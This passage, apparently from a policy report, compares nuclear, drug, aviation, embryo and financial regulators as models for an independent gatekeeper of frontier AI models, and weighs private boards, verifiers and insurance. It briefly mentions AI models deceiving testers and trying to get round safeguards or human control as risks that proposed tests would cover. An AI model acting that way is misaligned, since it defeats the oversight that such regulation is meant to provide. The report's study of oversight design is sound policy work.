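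Two features of the procedure made this refusal much easier. The reactor stayed shut throughout the nine years, so the authority lost nothing by taking its time. The burden of proof was also on the company, which had to show that the fault would not move and could not do so. The AI bills mostly put that burden on the government. If a developer had to show that its model was safe enough, a gatekeeper could refuse because the evidence was poor.

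Tsuruga was a fairly mild test of independence from government. Japan's leaders wanted reactors restarted in general, but a single reactor with a possibly active fault beneath it mattered little to them.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) famous refusal to approve thalidomide was technically a series of delays. The drug company William S. Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency a month earlier.

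The law then favoured the company, because a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. Most of the AI proposals have a similar default. Kelsey replied that the application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Merrell contacted her or her superiors dozens of times to press for a faster decision. In February 1961 she read in a British medical journal that some patients had suffered nerve damage. She asked for more data and began to wonder what the drug might do to a fetus. In November, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it there. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962.

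About 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects from thalidomide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken the drug abroad. Merrell had also given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigational" drug, a use that the law then barely regulated. The FDA controlled sales but not trials, much as a check before an AI model's release does not cover the developer's internal use of it.

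Kelsey succeeded because she could pause the review deadline, her superiors backed her, and she had some luck, since the decisive evidence arrived before Merrell lost patience. To avoid relying on luck again, Congress amended the law in 1962 to require the FDA's explicit approval before a drug could be sold, and to make companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

### Reputation as a source of power

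The FDA has much less formal independence than the AEC had. It sits inside the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can fire its commissioner at will. Yet it often refuses powerful companies. It receives 100 to 150 new drug applications a year and approves about 60 percent of them (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*).

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on capture, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power rests on its reputation among many audiences, including doctors, patients, scientists, judges and members of Congress. Newspapers made Kelsey a heroine and President Kennedy gave her a medal. After that, a politician who overruled the agency risked looking like someone who would have allowed thalidomide onto the market. Companies learned to design their trials the way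 the FDA's reviewers wanted long before applying for approval, because a company that annoyed the reviewers might wait years for its revenue. The agency also came to define the concepts everyone used, such as the successive phases of a clinical trial.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasizes the FDA's control over access to the market. Drug companies obey the agency because they cannot sell a drug without its approval, and they produce evidence about their drugs because approval depends on it. Technology companies, by contrast, can treat a fine as a routine expense.

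A good reputation can give a gatekeeper some independence even from those who could withdraw its power. A president can legally dismiss the FDA's commissioner over one drug, but the agency's reputation can make that politically damaging. For decades this deterred open interference. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, became the first health secretary to publicly overrule the agency on a drug when she blocked its decision to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and reversed it.

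An agency's reputation protects it less when its audiences divide along party lines. In March 2025 the Trump administration forced out Peter Marks, the FDA's senior vaccine official, after he clashed with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Kennedy's supporters already distrusted the agency, so its reputation among doctors did little to deter him.

A new AI gatekeeper would start without a reputation and might struggle to earn one. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide was close to a natural experiment, because the public could compare American children with German ones. If an AI gatekeeper refuses a dangerous model and no other country releases a similar one, nobody sees what the refusal prevented. If another country does release one, the harm may spread to the country that refused it.

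Concern for its reputation can also make an agency too strict, because people can see the patients harmed by a bad drug but can't identify those who died waiting for a good one. An AI gatekeeper would be in a similar position if it delayed a model that would have helped researchers find a cure.

### Fees, deadlines and rushed approvals

By the late 1980s patients and companies were complaining about slow drug reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to speed up its reviews and decide 90 percent of applications by a deadline. Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs in 1997, and it is now 10 months. The deadline for priority drugs is six months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the fees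 paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

Critics said from the beginning that the fees would make the FDA depend on the industry (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). A company can't punish a reviewer by withholding its fee, because the FDA keeps the fee even if it refuses the application. But the industry does have leverage over the fee programme, which expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the companies, which gives them a say in the schedule but doesn't let them buy an approval.

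In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the schedule's effect on safety. They found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline, and that drugs approved in those months were more often withdrawn from the market later or given a "black box" warning, the strongest kind that the FDA puts on a label. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five severe warnings, said many more were missing from the agency's own records, and recalculated. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and revised figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005.

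| | Approved close to the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs (revised) | 88 | 226 |
| Serious trouble, original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Serious trouble, revised figures | 15% | 5% |

The threefold difference rests on very few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second by the revised percentages. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. But if closer inspection cleared just four of those 13 drugs, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the dispute over which warnings to count could plausibly affect that many.

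Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used richer data and again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious explanations. After cleaning the data and accounting for other factors, they found no robust or significant relationship. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Carpenter's team was defending its earlier finding and Nardinelli worked for the FDA as an economist.

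Cohen and colleagues studied informal deadlines, which no law imposes. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6 percent of drug approvals fell in December, more than twice the share that an even spread would give. Approvals also jumped at the end of each month and before national holidays. The jump before Thanksgiving occurred only in the United States, and the jump before the Lunar New Year only in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The December drugs were not more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to reach reviewers at Christmas. The most likely explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of a month or year.

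This supports the idea that hurried reviewers let more problems through, whether or not the 2008 numbers are right. Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews led to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they do not conclude that rushing did harm overall.

They also asked why hurried officials approve drugs instead of refusing them. They concluded that everyone can count approvals at once, while side effects take years to appear, and that companies and patient groups both press for approval. An AI gatekeeper with a 30-day window would face stronger versions of all these pressures. One remedy they suggest is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before final clearance. For an AI model, the second review would have to come before anyone published the weights.

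### Whether the drug model suits AI

Carpenter has been cautious about applying the FDA's methods to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation, which they define as requiring a company to carry out a minimum of experiments and then get a government licence that depends on the results. They found several ways it fits frontier AI badly.

A drug is a fixed molecule sold at a stated dose for a stated illness, whereas a model changes whenever someone retrains it or connects it to new tools, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product that needs a new licence. Regulators also know roughly which harms to look for in a drug trial, but experts disagree about what the worst harms from AI would be and how likely they are. A bad drug mostly hurts those who take it, while a model can also harm people who never used it. Many companies share responsibility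 for a finished AI product, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it.

Harm that spreads is the most serious problem for a gatekeeper, because it undermines the experiment that approval depends on. A drug company can test on a few thousand volunteers and stop. Those volunteers also resemble later patients, so their reactions are some evidence of what will happen after approval, whereas AI testers cannot draw a sample of future attackers.

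Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation, but they wanted governments to learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and improve the tests first. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges serious consideration of an approval regime, but it too lists preparations that should be made before applying one to frontier models. The order also matters for independence, because an agency that starts issuing licences before good tests exist will have to rely on developers' own evidence and may never stop doing so.

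The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models but explicitly excluded the agency's political economy, including its fees and its dealings with the industry. Those parts of the FDA's history are the most relevant to whether a gatekeeper can stay independent.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner before any airline may fly it. The president appoints its administrator to a five-year term with the Senate's consent, but no law protects the administrator from dismissal. Like the AEC, the FAA once had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in Florida.

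The FAA has never had enough engineers to check a whole aircraft, so for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf. Until 2009, the FAA appointed these people at Boeing, and they reported to FAA engineers. Under a new system, Boeing selected and managed them. About 1,500 employees on Boeing's payroll came to act for the FAA, with a few dozen FAA staff to oversee them.

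The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the nose down automatically based on data from a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty reading triggered the software and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

A panel of experts from nine countries' aviation authorities and NASA reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood the software well enough to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who most needed to know did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

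Staff of the House transportation committee published the harshest account in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. They found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. Boeing recorded the result as potentially catastrophic, but its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. The staff also cited a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure, and found other cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

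Not everyone blamed delegation. An advisory committee that the transportation secretary appointed found in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that Congress should not dismantle it. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Government engineers might have missed the fault too, since Boeing also misled the FAA's own staff.

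The FAA's behaviour after the first crash is harder to excuse, because in December 2018 it estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and the EU soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, after most of the world's regulators. It then kept the MAX on the ground for 20 months, which shows that it could refuse Boeing once it had decided to.

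A December 2020 law restored the FAA's power to approve each of Boeing's representatives and banned managers from interfering with them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production for more than a year and a half.

The aircraft case is the best guide to a system in which AI developers assess themselves on behalf of a regulator. The government evaluators in the SAFE draft would face some of the same social pressure but would not depend on the developer for their pay or promotion.

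In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX, which now builds frontier models, $633,009 over rocket launches. Elon Musk demanded that the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, resign. Whitaker left on the day Trump took office, less than two years into his five-year term. He did not say that Musk was the reason, and a change of president often brings new agency heads, but other regulators of Musk's companies will have noticed that he left after Musk demanded it.

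### Embryo research in Britain

In 1990 the British parliament made it a crime to create or keep human embryos outside the body without a licence, and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license fertility clinics and research. The law followed an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which had proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory.

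The act guards against domination by specialists. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor, an embryo researcher or someone who funds such research. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups, so specialists can explain the science but can be outvoted. The health secretary appoints members for terms of up to three years and can remove them only on limited grounds, such as long absence or unfitness. The limit on specialists directly addresses cultural capture, because most members never belonged to the profession. An AI gatekeeper could copy this limit fairly easily, because it needs experts to run tests but not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

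The HFEA does refuse applications. In 2002 it turned down Michelle and Jayson Whitaker, who wanted to select an embryo whose tissue would match their seriously ill son. They went to a clinic in Chicago, and their second son was born the next year. The HFEA changed its policy in 2004. It could not stop British patients from using an American clinic, and AI developers could move abroad even more easily than patients.

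The authority has also licensed research that ministers at first opposed. In December 2006 the government proposed to ban research on embryos made with human DNA and animal eggs. The authority consulted the public and in January 2008 licensed two such projects. By then ministers had changed their minds, so the authority did not have to defy them.

British governments have tried twice to get rid of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Labour dropped a plan to merge it with another regulator in 2007, after a parliamentary committee criticised the idea. In 2010 the new coalition government announced that it would abolish the authority to save money and divide its work between other bodies. Most respondents to the consultation objected, and ministers dropped the plan in January 2013. Many researchers and clinics had defended the regulator because a licence from a trusted body protected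 them from public suspicion. Such support is useful, but a regulator can't rely on it if it begins refusing its supporters' applications.

Parliament also made the authority's job easier by settling the hardest moral question itself, with a 14-day limit on growing embryos for research. In 2024 the authority recommended extending the limit to 28 days, but only Parliament can do that. The limit is clear and easy for an inspector to check, and nobody has found an equally simple one for an AI model.

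The HFEA has faced less commercial pressure over embryo research than the other regulators faced in their fields. Universities and public funders pay for most embryo research in Britain, so no laboratory loses $2 billion when a licence comes late. The authority has struggled more with fertility treatment, where clinics are increasingly commercial and fees provide most of its income. It has complained that it can suspend or revoke a clinic's licence but cannot impose fines, and has little control over unproven extra treatments that clinics sell.

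### The cases compared

All of these regulators had the legal power to refuse, so the table shows how they used it.

| Regulator | Refusals | Who paid | Who could dismiss its heads | What changed its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | Some, but it approved a reactor its experts doubted | Congress | The president, for cause | Congress split it in 1974 |
| NRC | Few outright; Oklo in 2022 | Mostly industry fees | The president, in practice at will since 2025 | The 2025 order and dismissal |
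| Japan's NISA | Seldom used its powers | Government | The industry minister | Parliament replaced it in 2012 |
| Japan's present authority | Tsuruga 2 in 2024 | Government | The prime minister, on limited grounds | Choice of new members in 2014 |
| FDA | Routine | Congress and industry fees | The president, at will | Thalidomide; fees and deadlines from 1992 |
| FAA | Grounded the MAX late | Government; Boeing paid its own representatives | The president, at will | Delegation to Boeing, partly reversed in 2020 |
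| HFEA | Some, including the Whitakers in 2002 | Mostly fees on treatment | The health secretary, on limited grounds | Survived two plans to end it |

In these cases, protection from dismissal did not predict willingness to refuse. The AEC's commissioners had that protection but let their enthusiasm for nuclear power sway them, while the FDA's commissioner lacks it and the agency refuses drugs every month. Procedure seems to matter more. Japan's present nuclear regulator and the modern FDA can both refuse an application before the applicant proceeds, and the applicant must supply the proof. Industry fees do not neatly explain the outcomes either, since the worst failure was at NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, which the government funded.

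Seven regulators are too few, and differ in too many ways, to establish any of this, because several explanations fit equally well. Japan's authority, for example, may refuse because of its statute or because people there remember Fukushima. The sample is also skewed towards famous cases. People write histories of agencies that prevented a disaster or failed to, but hardly anyone studies regulators that quietly did adequate work for 40 years, or those whose mistakes never came to light.

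Frontier AI also moves much faster. Drug companies usually spend five to ten years on human trials before they apply for approval. If a developer finishes a leading model every four months, as in the earlier example, it would complete four more during the NRC's new 18-month limit and 27 during the nine years of the Tsuruga review. If a gatekeeper waited that long for a company to prove its case, it would stop the industry altogether, so the strongest default in these histories would be far more disruptive in AI.

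Most of the improvements also came after an accident. Thalidomide led to the FDA's modern powers, Fukushima to Japan's new nuclear authority, and two crashes to the FAA's control over Boeing's representatives. The countries survived these accidents and rewrote their laws. For AI, legislatures would do better to learn from smaller incidents, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but they can do so only if developers report them in full.

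## Private regulators under government supervision

The regulator of American stockbrokers is legally a private nonprofit corporation, and the president cannot dismiss its board. Since *Trump v. Slaughter* let presidents dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies, the board's protection from dismissal has become one of the main arguments for setting up a similar body for frontier AI.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Its members are the firms it regulates, and a government agency oversees it. Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, horse racing and the reliability of the electricity grid.

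### How FINRA works

Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA to stay in business. Members' fees pay for its work, so it does not need money from Congress. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA drafts its own rules but needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's existing rules. Once the SEC has approved a rule, every member firm must obey it. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and its hearing officers decide disputed cases. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

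The Cato Institute recounts that a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over many more rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects the same to happen to a private AI regulator, which would survive in name while federal officials made more and more of its decisions.

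FINRA's critics think it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. However, SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, who may prefer a harsher regulator, and there can be good reasons to use a new power slowly.

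An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would find it even harder to be strict. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little loss of fees. With only about five frontier developers, an AI body would lose about a fifth of its membership by expelling one.

### Mark Thomas's design

The leading developers already belong to a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on risk. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law graduate who has worked at technology start-ups and the White House budget office, argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that the forum lacked compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. Thomas's July design would add all three.

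Any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computational operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Members would not control the threshold, because they could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

Thomas considers the board perhaps the most important part of the design. Developers would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The nominee would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

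The double majority should produce governors the industry respects, but it also lets the industry keep out anyone it fears. On a board the size of FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block every strict candidate. If three independent seats fell vacant and the industry governors refused all replacements, they would outnumber the remaining governors ten to nine. The statute would need to keep independent governors in their seats until their successors took office, or let someone else fill a vacant seat after a few months.

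The body's technical staff would draft the rules. The supervisor could set a deadline for a rule on a given subject and write the rule itself if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because it would otherwise be in the members' interest to write one set of rules that met the statute's minimum and then stop.

Separate enforcement staff would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety evaluations before a company could use it, even internally. If a developer contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The few cases they could not settle would go to formal adjudication, then on appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The body would impose lighter measures such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions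 of models already in use. The design leaves open whether a new model stays off the market during the appeals, which could take longer than the model's commercial life.

Thomas expects the members to favour enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised, but this is doubtful with so few companies. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay costs a developer $2 billion and earns each of its four rivals $250 million. If every developer had one model delayed in a year, each would lose $2 billion from its own delay and gain $1 billion from the others' delays. All five would be better off if the body delayed nobody, and since they meet repeatedly, they could come to an unwritten agreement not to support delays.

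The funding is the strongest part of the design. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's annual allocation would pay for ten. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing power, a charge of 0.1 percent would pay for 300 engineers. No developer could cut the payment after an unwelcome decision, although some suppliers, such as Google, are also developers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so the supervisor could not leave the body short of money either.

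Developers outside the United States would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. For models with published weights, the supervisor could keep a register of cleared versions, and anyone who deployed one would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still evade these rules.

### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

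Google published a similar idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* on 25 June 2026. Its "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, would have a board of independent directors and industry representatives, and a government agency with an "ultimate veto" would supervise it. Google says the body could pay market salaries and obtain security clearances for its staff.

At first, though, Google's version would have very little power to refuse. Each developer would write its own safety framework, hire an auditor to check its compliance once a year, and attest to its compliance before releasing a new model. The developer could respond to the auditor's findings before the report became final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".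 Tests of the models themselves against common standards would come later. Until then, the auditor would be in much the same position as one in Gujarat under the old rules.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The white paper's test for a frontier model supports this objection, because it would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not a model's ability to evade human control.

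Three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further than its parent company. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body that would also test for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had not seen. If necessary, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

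Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Without one, the companies that fund the body would help decide when its tests were good enough to be compulsory.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal reported in July that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it and that Trump had not yet seen it. Under the plan, Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would help AI companies set the standards. Gadinis wrote in September that the body would report to a Treasury official rather than the SEC. The choice of supervisor matters less than it once did, because the president can now dismiss either one. But the SEC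 has long experience supervising private regulators, although, as Thomas points out, it lacks the expertise and secure facilities to judge a model's usefulness for biological weapons.

| Proposal | Board | Money | What happens before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Independent majority, acceptable to the industry | Charge on computing suppliers | The model must pass the body's tests |
| Google | Independent and industry members | Industry | The developer attests that it followed its own framework |
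| Hassabis | Includes independent and open-source experts | Mostly industry | Voluntary review, later a compulsory pass |
| Treasury plan, as reported | Not known | Not known | Some form of safety vetting |

### Does a private board restore independence?

Thomas accepts that any federal supervisor will now follow the president, and argues that independence would come from the private board. Under this design, a president angry about a refusal could not dismiss the board's governors, which is an advantage over an agency like Sunstein's proposed commission.

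The president would still have other ways to influence the body. The White House could use the supervising agency to veto new governors, cut the budget to the statutory minimum and impose rules. Thomas would restrain the rule-making with public comment, written reasons, limits on subject matter and court review. But the agency would also hear appeals, so it could overturn a refusal without changing the board or the rules.

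Congress could not simply abolish that appeal, because the Constitution restricts what private bodies may do with government power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the restriction to a 1936 case about the coal industry. Congress had let the largest producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck this down, largely because it let companies regulate their competitors. Four years later the Court accepted a revised law under which boards of producers only proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

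The supervision can be light. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose private administrator calculates figures that a federal agency uses to set companies' contributions. The challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped the figures, but the Court replied that the agency's approval was enough "regardless of how freely given". An AI body could therefore write nearly all the rules, as long as a government agency formally adopted them.

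Enforcement is less settled, and a refusal is closer to enforcement than to rule-making. The test case concerns a private authority that polices doping and safety in American horse racing under FTC supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reported that on 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, held that the authority's enforcement power was unconstitutional. The court had reached the same result before and concluded that the telephone case did not change it (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The authority could investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's permission, and its penalties took effect at once unless someone suspended them. The court thought a review at the end came too late.

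The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld the same law. It reasoned that the FTC could review every penalty and write rules requiring the authority to ask permission first. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the petitions were still pending on 8 September.

If the Fifth Circuit is right, an AI body could probably recommend that a model stay off the market, but a government agency would have to give the order. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the body itself might be able to block the model, and the agency could reverse the decision afterwards. Under either approach, the agency could overrule the body. FINRA faces a similar limit on expulsion, its most severe penalty. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

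The 1936 coal case also raises a problem for Thomas's board, on which industry governors would vote on disputes about a competitor's model. Congress could reduce the problem by excluding industry governors from decisions about individual models. This would also help limit the mutual leniency described above.

A court might also decide that the body was not private. The Supreme Court has twice treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government, even though its statute says it is not. The main reasons were that the government created Amtrak, gave it public goals and controlled its board. If a court reached the same conclusion about an AI body, the president could probably dismiss its governors under *Slaughter*. Congress would have to give the supervisor enough control to satisfy the rule on private power, but not so much that the body became a government agency.

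The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, another of Google's examples, shows how this can go wrong. The board, which supervises auditors, is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated them as federal officers and struck down a rule that made them hard to remove. In June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office, the SEC removed the board's chairman.

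Some lawyers think FINRA's own structure is unconstitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, the litigation group Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law even though its officials were not appointed as the Constitution requires. WLF is an advocate on this question and has filed a brief making the same argument in a pending case. If the courts agreed, Congress could hardly build an AI body on the same model.

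Thomas's claim therefore holds for routine decisions. A busy or indifferent supervisor will approve most of what a respected private board proposes, and the SEC rarely edits FINRA's rules. The board is least protected from government interference when the president cares about a particular model, because the law requires Congress to leave the final decision to the government.

The Cato Institute would accept that limit and give private bodies no coercive powers. Specialised organisations would test for particular dangers, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. An agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to keep a model off the market. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…*, likewise thinks that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it.

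### Verifiers that compete for clients

FINRA has no competitor, so a broker who finds it too strict cannot choose another regulator. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different system called regulatory markets. The government would set the safety results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one but could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, which should encourage them to invent better ways of checking models, perhaps using AI tools.

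In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a voluntary version of the idea. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. This protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose internal model escaped and did damage.

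Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that this arrangement separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. A California bill based on it failed in the 2026 session, but Connecticut passed a law setting up a trial with up to five independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations.

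Competition gives developers a reason to look for lenient verifiers, and Ball proposes to counter this with collective punishment. If a careless verifier let a client cause serious harm, the commission could revoke the verifier's licence, and all its other clients would lose their legal protection too. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid a verifier with reckless clients.

Whether this works depends on how likely developers think revocation is. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $100 million a year in safety work, and the legal protection is worth $1 billion. The developer will prefer the lenient verifier unless it expects more than a 10 percent chance each year of losing the protection. So far, serious harm has been rarer than that. If all five frontier developers chose the same verifier, a commission might not dare to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose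 the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

Ball also suggests limiting how many former industry employees a verifier may hire and making staff sell their shares in AI companies. These rules would help with personal conflicts of interest, but the verifier as a business would still depend on its clients.

Ball's verifiers could not stop a release. They could at most withdraw a certificate, and the developer could then go ahead without the legal protection or look for another verifier. The protection might even make a certified developer less careful, because the developer would no longer pay for some of the harm. Ball allows for a weaker version in which full protection ends above a certain amount, such as $500 million of property damage. That version seems much better, because a gatekeeper's main purpose is to prevent damage above that amount.

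### Insurance instead of verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Unlike a verifier, which keeps its fee even if it passes a dangerous model, an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay for the damage.

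LawAI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for protecting them, so spends too little on fire safety. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood pays fewer claims when any house becomes safer, so it has a stronger reason to insist on precautions. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly finance safety research that no single developer would pay for.

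Compulsory insurance could also give insurers the power to refuse a release. If a developer needed cover before releasing a model, it would have to wait until an insurer agreed to provide it. The developer could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that charged too little would risk its own money.

However, an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it has promised to pay. In the earlier example, $100 million of safety work cuts the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.1 percent, which saves $1 billion of expected harm. With $10 billion of cover, the same work saves the insurer only $20 million, so it would have no financial reason to require the work. The cover would have to reach $50 billion for the insurer's savings to match the cost, whereas the American scheme for nuclear accidents provides about $16 billion. Insurance would therefore suit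 frauds and ordinary cyberattacks much better than the rare disasters that people most want a gatekeeper to prevent.

Insurers may also be unable to judge the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built a way to verify customers' security. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI. A frontier developer that needed insurance to release a model would have to give the insurer's experts access, but there are few such experts.

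The two ideas could be combined, with developers buying insurance and insurers choosing and paying licensed verifiers. A lenient verifier would then cost the insurer money rather than save it money. This removes the worst incentive for harms that the policy covers in full, but the government would still have to set a standard for disasters whose losses exceed the coverage.

### Accounting standards and credit ratings

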